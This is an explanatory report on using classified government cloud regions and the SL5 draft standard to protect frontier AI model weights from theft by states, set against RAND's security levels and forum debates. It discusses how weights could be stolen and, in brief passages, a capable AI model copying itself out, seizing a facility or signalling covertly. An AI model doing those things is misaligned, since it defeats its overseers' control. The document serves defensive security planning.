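# Using Classified Government Cloud Regions to Protect Frontier AI Model Weights

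## Classified cloud regions and security levels for model weights

A classified cloud region is a group of data centres, with no connection to the public internet, that a commercial cloud company runs to hold government secrets. Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened its first for US Top Secret data in 2014. Microsoft and Google have since won US government approval for similar systems, and Oracle sells to the same customers.

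Classified cloud regions might also protect AI model weights, though they were not designed for that purpose. Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI run their most capable models mostly on commercial servers, where a foreign intelligence service could try to copy the models' weights. A classified region already has guards, cleared staff and government approval, so putting a model inside one might protect it from state spies sooner than building a secure data centre from the ground up. How well this would work depends on what the approval covers and how much security it takes to keep out a determined state.

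### Model weights and the value of a copy

A trained AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little until the model performs well. The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best of its time, are stored in files that total terabytes. Anyone who has these files and enough suitable chips can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US policy research organization RAND, explains that weights need guarding because they combine nearly everything expensive about a model: the computing, the data and the improvements in method. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so a thief who avoids the training cost can use the model for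 very little. The thief also needs the architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but RAND considers it harder to keep secret than the weights, and a skilled thief might work it out from them.

A developer can watch for dangerous requests and close accounts on its own service, but these safeguards do not apply to a stolen copy running on someone else's machines, and the developer cannot recall that copy. RAND knew of at least one such leak, and perhaps a second, involving a model that ranked among the best at the time. RAND sets aside models whose developers publish the weights on purpose, because there is nothing left to protect.

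Weights are also easier to defend than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources, but terabytes of weights are harder to move unnoticed. If hardware limits a link to one megabit per second, sending a one-terabyte file over it would take about 93 days.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND worked out how much defence is enough by assessing what different attackers could do. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 people from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways of getting at model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery to armed break-ins, and estimated which of these each of five classes of attacker could carry out. Each security level (SL) corresponds to one class.

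| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular updates, a cloud provider's ordinary protections |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, logs of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central control of copies, narrow software interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
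| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, strict limits on hardware and software suppliers, eight independent layers |

A security level describes which attackers a system can keep out. The measures RAND lists for each level are its estimate of the minimum, not a complete standard or a compliance scheme. A developer could implement every measure and still fall short of the level, or reach it by other means.

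SL4 and SL5 are the security levels that matter for theft by states, and they differ in how highly a state prioritizes stealing the model. SL4 covers operations that leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 times a year. SL5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritize most, for which RAND envisions roughly 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND is less confident about stopping these stronger attackers. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" SL4 attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most SL5 attackers.

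The upper levels are less convenient and more expensive. At SL4, a developer builds its most critical checks into hardware instead of trusting software. This includes confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted or isolated even from the machine's operator. At SL5, weights outside production use are kept on a network with no outside connection, under rules meant to stop even an authorized person from taking large amounts of data out of the room. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

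The experts behind these lists agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, and whether limits on output rate do much good. "SL4" and "SL5" are therefore useful names for a degree of threat, but the measures listed for them are informed guesses.

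SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its Top Secret intelligence, which links the scale to classified regions. This is one of more than fifteen items in the SL5 list, and SL5 also includes everything in SL1 to SL4. A later draft standard for SL5 is far more detailed.

### US classification and the rules for holding secrets

The US government classifies information at three main levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to the German broadcaster DW. The level depends on how much harm disclosure could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Some intelligence material is further restricted as Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). To see it, a person needs both a clearance and specific admission to the relevant compartment.

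A private company's model weights are not classified merely because they are valuable, so a developer that used a classified region would be relying on protection designed for another kind of secret.

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, grades cloud services by Impact Level. Levels 2, 4 and 5 cover increasingly sensitive unclassified data, and Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers data classified up to Secret. Announcements from 2026 also mention an Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

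US intelligence agencies work under Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs). ICD 503 governs computer systems, including how an agency weighs the risk of running a system and who may accept that risk. ICD 705 governs rooms and buildings. Staff may ordinarily store and discuss sensitive compartmented information (SCI) only in a space that meets ICD 705, called an SCI facility, or SCIF. SCIF rules cover walls, doors, locks, alarms, soundproofing and, where the threat warrants it, shielding against the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off.

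### How a region and a workload gain approval

Approval begins with the site. Before a building can hold SCI, an accrediting official reviews the construction plans under ICD 705 and then inspects the finished space. The resulting accreditation covers the physical facility and does not assess whether the software inside is sound.

The computer systems go through a separate process. The provider selects security measures from NIST Special Publication 800-53, a federal catalogue that covers everything from passwords to staff screening to disaster recovery. It documents how it has implemented each measure, and assessors test whether the description is accurate. An authorizing official then reviews the results and, if they judge the remaining risk acceptable for a particular purpose, signs an authorization to operate (ATO). The official can sign while known weaknesses remain, usually with a plan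 to fix them. AWS lists both ICD 503 and the NIST catalogue as the basis for its Top Secret cloud, though it cites the catalogue's fourth revision, which NIST replaced in 2020.

For Secret defence data, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's network and computing agency, assesses cloud services against the IL6 requirements and issues provisional authorizations. A provisional authorization allows defence agencies to build on a service but does not approve the systems they build.

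Each service added to an accredited region needs its own approval, which can take a long time. Redmond Channel Partner's *Top Secret Azure Cloud for Feds* (2021) reports that Microsoft's Top Secret cloud had its ICD 503 authorization in August 2021. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that 26 more products had gained authorization there, including Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. In a later post, Microsoft (2025) reported that DISA had approved the same service for Secret data that February. Part of the gap between 2021 and 2025 reflects how new Azure OpenAI was.

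In the final step, a customer agency seeks approval to run its application in an approved region. The agency can rely on what the provider has already shown about buildings, guards and hardware, which practitioners call inheriting controls, but it must account for its own software, user accounts and settings. The agency's authorizing official then signs an ATO for that workload.

AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, which AWS opened to defence contractors in June 2026, is an example of the two stages. Amazon holds DISA's provisional authorization for the service at IL6. Each contractor then needs approval for its own classified work from a different agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, before it connects its secure facility to the region over a private line. Northrop Grumman was the first contractor to complete this process.

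The same division would apply to a developer's model. Weights stored in an accredited region would inherit the provider's protections, but the program that loads the weights, the accounts that can access them and the process for delivering new versions would still need separate assessments. Who may become a tenant is another question.

### How a classified region differs from commercial cloud and GovCloud

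In an ordinary commercial region, customers from almost anywhere rent shared infrastructure, reach it over the internet and get help from support staff around the world. Security depends mainly on software that keeps customers apart and on the provider's control of its own employees.

A classified cloud region differs from a commercial one in its network, staff and facilities. AWS describes its Top Secret cloud as completely isolated, physically and by network, with cleared US citizens on hand around the clock. *Technical Comparison & Benefits*, a guide from the Microsoft cloud reseller Carahsoft, gives a similar account of Azure Government Secret and Azure Government Top Secret. Both are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet or to less trusted networks. Both are housed in ICD 705-accredited facilities in the continental United States, and only screened and cleared US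 personnel operate them. The locations of the Top Secret sites are undisclosed.

An air gap of this kind still leaves the region connected to other classified systems. Azure Government Secret has a direct link to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret data, according to Microsoft's list of authorizations. AWS offers dedicated lines from a customer's own network into its Secret cloud. Analysts and military staff need these connections to reach their data, but a spy who got onto one of the connected networks would be closer to the region than anyone on the public internet. RAND's SL5 benchmark is stricter, with stored weights kept on a completely isolated network.

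AWS GovCloud, which is easy to mistake for a classified region, opened in 2011 for sensitive but unclassified government data, such as export-controlled technical information. AWS says it supports data up to Impact Levels 4 and 5 and that US citizens operate it on US soil. GovCloud is separate from AWS's commercial regions, but customers can reach it over the internet. Azure Government, Microsoft's equivalent, also supports data only up to Impact Level 5.

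GovCloud has one feature that bears directly on weights. AWS says nobody can access prompts, answers or weights while a model is running there, including AWS operators and the companies that supply the models. AWS attributes this to its server hardware, which isolates the workload and can prove what software is running. This is the vendor's own claim, and it doesn't address how weights arrive or where else they are stored. It does suggest that some of the protection a developer would want comes from engineering and has little to do with security clearances or physical barriers.

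When a model is announced for a government cloud, its weights are not necessarily behind an air gap. For example, on 1 September 2026 AWS made Claude Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's most capable generally available frontier model, available in GovCloud, a restricted government environment that is not air-gapped (AWS, 2026).

### Classified regions in operation

AWS has the longest record of running classified cloud regions. AWS's *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025* lists the earlier steps: Top Secret-East in 2014, which AWS calls the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work; a Secret region in 2017; and the announcement of Top Secret-West in 2021. Secret-West launched on 22 October 2025. AWS (2025) stressed in its launch notice that the new region offers lower latency for users in the western United States and the ability to keep a system running if one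 region fails. Each of these four regions consists of several separate groups of data centres.

Microsoft runs Azure Government Secret in three regions, each more than 500 miles from the others. It opened the third after the service gained its IL6 and ICD 503 approvals. Azure Government Top Secret has been in service since August 2021. Both services are also authorized for special access programmes, the Defense Department's tightly restricted projects.

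Google came later with a different kind of product. Its air-gapped cloud, Google Distributed Cloud, combines hardware and software that can run on a customer's own premises, so it need not be a fixed region. In April 2024, according to Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*, it gained approval for Top Secret and Secret work by the intelligence agencies and Top Secret work by the Defense Department. It gained IL6 authorization, which covers the department's Secret data, in May 2025, according to Palmer (2025), a vice-president in Google's public sector business. Oracle also runs isolated cloud regions for US national security customers, and in May 2026 it became the eighth company to agree to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

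Allied governments are also buying classified cloud services. Australia announced in July 2024 that AWS would build a Top Secret cloud for its defence and intelligence agencies, at a cost of at least A$2 billion over ten years. British newspapers reported in 2021 that UK intelligence agencies had also hired AWS to store classified material.

### AI models already inside

An air-gapped region cannot send a user's question to a commercial server, so any model a provider offers there must run on accelerators inside the region, which requires a copy of its weights there. The providers' product announcements are therefore evidence that developers have already placed weights in classified infrastructure, if only to serve government customers.

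On AWS, customers reach such models through Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives access to several companies' models. Bedrock launched in the Top Secret cloud in January 2025 with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an Amazon text-search model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. AWS planned to add features later for building agents and for connecting a model to an agency's documents. Bedrock reached the Secret-East region in November 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) lists the launch models there as Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 (from Anthropic's Claude line for national security customers), Amazon's Nova Lite, and the text-search model.

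Microsoft offers OpenAI's models in its classified clouds. GPT-5.2 became available in both the Secret and Top Secret clouds on 15 January 2026, and Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026) says that government demand sped up the release. Microsoft's *Azure Government*, a running log of such announcements, lists Nvidia H200 accelerators in both clouds in December 2025 and confidential-computing machines at every classification level in March 2026. Those machines rely on a feature of AMD's general-purpose processors, so the announcement does not by itself establish that weights get the same protection on the accelerators, which do most of a large model's arithmetic.

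The newest models tend to appear first in unclassified government regions. When Microsoft brought OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family to government customers in September 2026, its *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) listed the models as available only in Azure Government, which is unclassified. A model described as available in "government cloud" can therefore be in either an unclassified region or an air-gapped classified one.

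Google's IL6 approval covers the Pro and Flash lines of its Gemini models, servers with accelerators, and the tamper-resistant devices that hold encryption keys. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, which the company last reviewed in April 2026, lists no version numbers for Pro and Flash, so readers can't tell from it how close the approved models are to Google's best.

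The list of models is still changing, for political reasons as much as technical ones. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with AWS, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, the startup Reflection and Oracle to deploy AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks. Breaking Defense noted that the Pentagon did not specify when the models would be available. Anthropic was not included, although classified networks already ran its Claude models inside software from the defence contractor Palantir, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using its Mythos model before public release. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department was close to removing Anthropic's models from all its classified AI work. Because the Defense Department is one of the main customers of AWS's classified regions, the Claude models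 that AWS launched there may have fewer users than the launch notices suggest.

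## Four views on using classified regions to protect weights

Few people have written directly about whether a developer should move its weights into a classified region to protect them from foreign spies. Most of the argument appears in forum comments, talks and policy reports on related subjects. Supporters of reuse would put weights in the regions the government already trusts with Top Secret data. Supporters of limited use would put only certain models or tasks there. Supporters of purpose-built facilities want to build new ones for AI, with government standards as a starting point. Sceptics doubt that government security keeps state spies out, or think moving would cost a developer too much.

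### A forum exchange about Anthropic's security policy

All four views came up within a few comments of each other in March 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. A change to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which describes how the company manages the risks of its models, prompted the discussion. Earlier versions of the policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own security standard. These levels do not match RAND's. The ASL-3 standard covered attacks by criminals and corporate espionage teams, but not by states that specifically target Anthropic. Most readers understood ASL-4 to cover state-backed attackers too.

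Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped the implied commitment to pause development if the company could not meet such standards. Karnofsky (2026), who had worked on the change at Anthropic, gave his own reasons for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the capabilities that called for protection against states within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or restricting deployment so tightly that the effect would be similar.

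In the March discussion, a commenter asked how this fitted with the US government's use of Claude on classified information. The commenter presumed that the government had a special version on special servers, which seemed to offer some robustness. Someone replied that using Claude for classified work and protecting its weights were different problems. The answer was that they are connected, because a system safe enough to handle large amounts of classified information every day is also safe enough to store weights.

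Two participants objected. One asked whether Chinese hackers had already breached Top Secret networks, when the stakes were probably lower, and whether those networks were much more secure now than a decade ago. The other thought the Top Secret deployment was probably reasonably secure, but pointed out that Anthropic also stores the same weights in many data centres connected to the internet. This participant argued that to stop doing so, the company would have to close its consumer product and lose 99% of its income.

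One participant then made a narrower case for classified servers, accepting that nobody could realistically protect models that serve the public, but thought a developer could still do its most advanced AI research on protected servers. Someone replied that this is not currently feasible, because keeping weights only on servers that can resist a state would require new infrastructure, and building it would halt the company's frontier training for months, if not years. Another commenter, who admitted to knowing little about the field, doubted that the usual controls for Secret or even Top Secret information would meet ASL-4, since states steal classified information fairly regularly.

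Nobody in the exchange offered evidence about past breaches or explained how they arrived at the length of the delay. The exchange is useful because it includes a brief statement of each view and shows where the sides disagree.

### Reusing regions that already hold Top Secret data

The argument for reuse has four steps:

1. The US government trusts classified regions with Top Secret information, which foreign intelligence services badly want.
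2. Weights are files on servers. If a region's buildings, networks and software can keep Top Secret files from those services, they can keep weights from them too.
3. The companies that run the regions have to guard against their own staff as well as outsiders, so they already know how to resist insiders.
4. The regions exist now, while new facilities would take years to build. A developer that moved in could have strong protection sooner.

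No policy institute or developer seems to have published this argument in full, and its clearest statements are forum comments. The closest an institute has come is one of the four options that RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares. Under that option, the government would extend FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, to authorize AI developers for federal use. A developer would submit a security plan, undergo an outside assessment and meet stricter requirements for more sensitive data.

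Mitch and colleagues expect this option to achieve a medium level of security. Standards for the most sensitive government uses would be strict, but only companies that wanted federal business would take part, and very demanding rules might drive those companies away. They give a high rating only to mandatory standards backed by law. Their option would involve approving a developer's own security practices, not moving its weights into a government region. Like the reuse view, it rests on the idea that a developer can become more secure by meeting the government's conditions for handling government work.

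A comparison of existing standards gives some support for reusing classified regions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current data centre standards rarely recommend adequate protection against the signals that equipment gives off, except for classified environments. A classified facility would therefore give a developer at least this protection, which ordinary data centres seldom have.

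### Whether Amazon's Top Secret work shows that it can stop insiders

The third step, about insiders, has had the most detailed debate. It began when Habryka argued, in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams while running its models on Amazon, Google and Microsoft machines in ordinary commercial data centres. A senior executive at one of these companies could send people to copy Claude's weights from a server that holds them. Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that one of the three had a team capable of this, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think it worth the risk within a year.

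Anthropic employees disagreed. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed models, including the cloud. Karnofsky replied that the scenario was outside the policy, which excluded "sophisticated insiders", and that executives were unlikely to approve such a theft at current levels of AI capability. Habryka objected that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that counting everyone at the cloud companies with access to the relevant machines would raise the number of sophisticated insiders from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to weights.

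In another LessWrong exchange in 2025, a participant defended Anthropic by pointing to Amazon's government work. As this defender understood it, confidential computing protects Claude's weights while they are in use, and a separate tamper-resistant device releases the decryption keys only when needed, all inside a guarded data centre. The defender added that the same cloud companies run systems for the US government at the Top Secret/SCI level, so they presumably have some of the best defences against insiders anywhere, and asked why anyone would assume those defences are too weak for Anthropic.

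The critic answered that a chip has to decrypt weights, at least briefly, to use them, so someone with physical control of the building can tamper with the server to make it write the weights to storage, or read them from the connection between the processor and its memory. The critic had never met a computer security specialist who thought an ordinary cloud data centre could protect data in memory from the executives who run it. The critic added that it is possible to build a data centre that could, and that Amazon's Top Secret cloud might be one, but that Claude's weights were also kept elsewhere.

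So the two sides disagreed less about the Top Secret cloud than about Amazon in general. The defender inferred from the classified work that Amazon's commercial data centres were probably well protected. The critic rejected that inference but left open whether the classified region itself would withstand an attack. A developer that moved its weights into that region would not need to rely on the inference, but would still depend on Amazon's employees there. The defender also said that large providers employ former state hackers whose jobs once included getting past advanced network defences, which weakens the case for trusting any such provider.

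### Using classified regions for some models and tasks

People who favour limited use start with the risk of connecting a model to the internet. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, told AI Frontiers in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and ensure that nobody can extract its weights through the connection. A public chatbot needs such a connection, but an intelligence agency's private copy and a model that a developer uses only for its own research do not.

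Nevo said that most work at an AI company does not require direct access to the full weights of its best model, so only small groups would have to work under SL5 conditions. A developer could therefore isolate the few models and projects that matter most to a foreign state and run the rest of its business as before.

This argument becomes stronger if the most valuable uses of AI move inside AI companies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* mainly with a developer close to automating AI research in mind. They expect such a developer to get more and more of a model's value from its own research, and less from selling access. Such a model would be a prime target for theft and could justify its cost without ever being offered to the public.

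Two policy proposals recommend limited use, but of new facilities rather than today's classified regions. In an essay on a national effort to secure AI, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommends small government-backed pilot sites that run finished models but do no pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The sites would do sensitive work for government clients and would be available in an emergency if a developer discovered only after training that a model was too dangerous to lose. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for sites that also only run finished models. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials, because their limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use.

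IFP comes closest to the idea of using existing government facilities. It wants federal agencies to study whether government and commercial sites could be refitted to SL5. *Securing Intelligence*, an MIT report by Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026), argues for air-gapped AI systems on different grounds, namely data sovereignty, security and privacy. Developers already offer models to government customers in classified regions on AWS and Azure, but none seems to have published a case for doing its own secret research there.

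### Building new facilities for AI

The purpose-built view has the most detailed literature and the most institutional support. Its main advocate is the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort involving government specialists, data centre operators and security staff from AI developers. In the talk *Security*, the group's co-leader, Thiergart (2025), summed up the approach as reusing and adapting what the government has where possible, and building new solutions where necessary. The group therefore agrees with supporters of reuse that government practice is valuable, but disagrees about how much of it a developer can adopt unchanged.

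One reason is staffing. Thiergart argued that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry and that a very large share of its technical staff are not US citizens. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* cites one measure by which nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. Thiergart also thinks that government-style compartments would slow research too much at a company that must keep pace with competitors, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote site beside a data centre.

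The threats also differ from those to Top Secret documents. Thiergart wants data centres to treat a capable AI model as a possible insider threat that might copy itself out or try to take control of the facility. Spies may also want a developer's methods, which can be only a few lines of code. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues write that protecting such methods against the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation.

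Supporters of this view therefore start from government rules and add to them. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as a set of changes to the federal NIST catalogue, took their building requirements from part of ICD 705, and left a detailed comparison with IL6 for later versions. The *SL5 Control Catalog* starts from IL6's controls but changes the selection and adds new ones. The Foundation for American Innovation also recommends starting from a proven baseline.

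The US government has begun work on AI-specific guidance. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from July, examines threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security. An August alert from the law firm Wiley, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), links the draft to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

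Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. They argue that work on buildings, hardware and staff vetting must therefore start years ahead, because none of these can be added at short notice. IFP argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation. After the pilots, it proposes full-scale sites that the government would own and run in partnership with companies, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

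Unlike some others in this camp, RAND thinks organizations could already build its secure sites with proven technology. Its design covers only running finished models, whereas the task force also wants to protect training and research, which involve more people and constantly changing software.

### Doubts about security and cost

Sceptics make two arguments. The first is that a Top Secret accreditation does not show that a system can keep states out. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk published on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens with the F-35 fighter jet as an example of what happens when a determined state wants something that a government or company has every reason to protect. If spies can get the secrets of a major weapons programme, a developer that relies on the same kind of protection should expect them to get its weights too. Frontier weights might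 be an even more attractive target, so they could be less safe than a system's past success with other secrets suggests.

The second argument is that strong security would slow AI development, and it applies even if the classified regions are secure. Karnofsky writes that if weights became a top target for the best-resourced states, making theft difficult would require extreme measures that are, in the near term, incompatible with fast AI development. He does not think Anthropic should slow down alone to put them in place. Some competitors are not far behind, and he expects they would treat a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

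Karnofsky also asks whether strong protection for weights is the best use of a security team, since the same effort might provide less security against a wider range of threats. He is writing about protection from states in general and does not discuss classified regions. The claim that moving to protected servers would halt training for months or years came from the March forum exchange.

A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the other. The participant who warned of a long halt to training also seems to have thought that the government's Top Secret deployment was reasonably secure. The obstacle for that participant was what a developer would have to give up or rebuild to keep its weights only there.

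### The questions that divide the four views

Much of this disagreement is about facts:

1. Do the controls behind a government accreditation cover what weights need? If they do, a developer could largely rely on them. If they leave out threats such as tampering with accelerators, the case for purpose-built facilities is stronger.
2. How have government-accredited systems fared against spies? Repeated thefts from air-gapped Top Secret systems would support the sceptics. Thefts mainly from contractors and unclassified networks would do much less damage to the case for reuse.
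3. How many accelerators do the classified regions hold? Serving a few government agencies takes far fewer than training a frontier model, so a shortage would rule out moving a whole business but might still allow limited use.
4. How long would a move take, and what would it cost? The answer depends on whether a developer moves a finished model, a research team or its entire training operation.
5. Does one protected copy help if the same weights are also on commercial servers? If a thief can simply take the other copy, limited use makes sense only for models that the developer keeps off those servers.
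6. Who gains control over a model inside government-accredited infrastructure? The forum exchanges barely touch on this, but a developer would need to know who could inspect the model, restrict its use or refuse to let it leave.

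## Comparing government accreditation with the controls weights need

IL6 and the SL5 draft standard both build on the same federal catalogue, NIST SP 800-53, so much of what a classified region has already shown the government would also count towards SL5. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, IL6 combines four sets of rules:

- the strictest tier of FedRAMP's cloud requirements
- CNSSI 1253, which selects controls for national security systems
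- an overlay for classified information
- the Defense Department's own additions to FedRAMP

Where two of these conflict, the later one takes precedence.

The SL5 draft does not mention ICD 503. An approval under that directive records that an official has accepted the risk, but it does not guarantee any particular defence that weights need.

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the draft in March 2026. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, and they say SL5 would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. They have not yet published their planned comparison with IL6, so the table is based on the draft and on public statements by governments and cloud companies. A provider may have protections that it does not advertise, so a particular region could do better than the table suggests.

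| Area | What the SL5 draft requires | What a classified region has | Supplied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | No connection to any outside network | No internet connection, but links to other classified networks | In part |
| Outbound limit | A hardware cap on data leaving the zone that holds weights | No cap in public descriptions | No |
| Software near the weights | Only tested and signed code | Approved services, plus whatever approved programs customers run | In part |
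| Buildings | Part of ICD 705, plus shielded racks | ICD 705 accreditation by a government official | Mostly |
| Accelerators | Chips that protect weights even from the server around them | Commercial chips | In part |
| Staff | Private vetting in five tiers | Government security clearances | Yes |
| Supply chain | Vetted suppliers, inspected parts, more than one source | Federal supply-chain rules and possible access to government programmes | In part |
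| Incoming data | Screening for content meant to corrupt or mislead a model | No equivalent in public descriptions | No |

### The weight enclave

The SL5 network has no connection to the outside world, but it can link several of a developer's own sites. If a developer rented space in a classified region, the provider would need to keep the developer's systems off the government networks and dedicated lines that other customers use.

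For links between an organisation's own sites, the draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, connected in series, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Government agencies and their contractors have an advantage because they can use encryption devices that the National Security Agency (NSA) has certified to a higher standard than the draft requires. Even so, Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand a state attacker. Their doubt also applies to classified regions, because these consist of several separate groups of data centres.

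The SL5 network contains a smaller zone called the weight enclave, which holds only the systems that need to read the weights directly, such as those that train the model, run it, adjust it or study its internal workings. Nobody can write and run code interactively there, and every program must pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature before it enters. Researchers work in the SL5 network outside the enclave, where they can test new code more freely. Experiments that an AI model designs also run outside the enclave, in confined environments with few privileges.

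Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Staff must use encrypted drives to carry out any data beyond the enclave's outbound limit. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions could make training one model across distant sites infeasible. They mention daily exchanges of drives as a speculative alternative.

A classified region could host an enclave like this but does not come with one. Government approval shows that a cloud service is acceptable for secrets at a certain level. It does not separate the few programs that must read a model's weights from the many that only need its outputs.

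### The limit on outbound data

The enclave's most distinctive protection is a cap on how fast data can leave it. The draft requires hardware to enforce this cap through "physical bandwidth limitation on outbound flows". Monitoring continues alongside the cap, which is meant to make theft too slow to succeed "even if attempts go undetected".

The draft leaves the speed to each developer, which must choose one slow enough that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long, given the size of its model and the attackers it expects. An appendix lists the exact thresholds as an open question.

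The speed matters because it determines how long the weights would take to leave. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, they could leave in 16,000 seconds (about 4.4 hours) at 1 gigabit per second, but would need 16 million seconds (about 185 days) at 1 megabit per second.

These times are for a thief who uses the whole link. A thief who used only a tenth of a 1-megabit link to try to avoid detection would need about five years. Smaller models need lower caps, because a thief could send 200 gigabytes over the full link in less than 19 days.

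A cap this tight still leaves room for useful work. At about 4.5 characters per token, 1 megabit per second carries roughly 28,000 tokens of plain text a second, which may be enough for a research group. A commercial service sending a million tokens a second would need about 36 megabits per second, and at that speed 2 terabytes could leave in about five days. The draft acknowledges that its cap assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Where that is not true, the developer must find other controls.

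A developer can send less data out of the enclave by putting systems that handle a lot of data inside it, or by combining results before releasing them. It can also send only a model's answer, without the reasoning the model writes first.

The cap has no effect on someone who carries a drive out of the building, so the draft also requires physical safeguards for drives. The cap also does little against distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one. Because distillation requires the model's outputs but not its weights, the draft treats outputs as assets that need protection too.

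### Why a general-purpose region has no such cap

Some cloud region customers need to move large amounts of data to copy it between sites, restore backups or share collections of records. AWS promoted its second Secret region partly as a way to keep systems running if the first fails, which requires a current copy of the data in both regions. A limit of 1 megabit per second would make such a service nearly useless.

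The government's rules do not fill the gap. The NIST control that the draft adapts requires an organization to prevent data theft and to test whether it can. NIST suggests watching for unusual traffic, disconnecting unneeded links and looking for hidden messages. None of these measures sets a fixed limit on how much data can leave, and most work only if someone notices the theft.

NIST's July 2026 draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239, comes closer. It says some high-security AI data centres can limit how fast data enters and leaves through their gateways. But the limit is optional, and the draft doesn't specify a rate.

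A provider could probably install a hardware cap for one customer, but the cap protects weights only if every route out of the enclave passes through it, including the routes for backups, administration and repairs. In a region with shared storage and management systems, the provider would have to redesign part of the region to separate those systems for the developer.

### Buildings

Classified regions come closest to SL5 in the physical security of their buildings. Besides the usual walls, alarms and soundproofing of a SCIF, the draft calls for interlocking doors to control entry and bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the protected area. Almost all of this comes from ICD 705, which an accredited region has already met.

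The SL5 draft goes further than ICD 705 on two points. Ordinary SCIF rules call for hardened and alarmed cable routes only where traffic is unencrypted. The draft requires them for all enclave traffic that leaves the protected area, encrypted or not. It also requires systems that process the protected models to sit in shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. The shielding would make it harder for spies to pick up those signals and for an advanced AI model to use them to communicate covertly.

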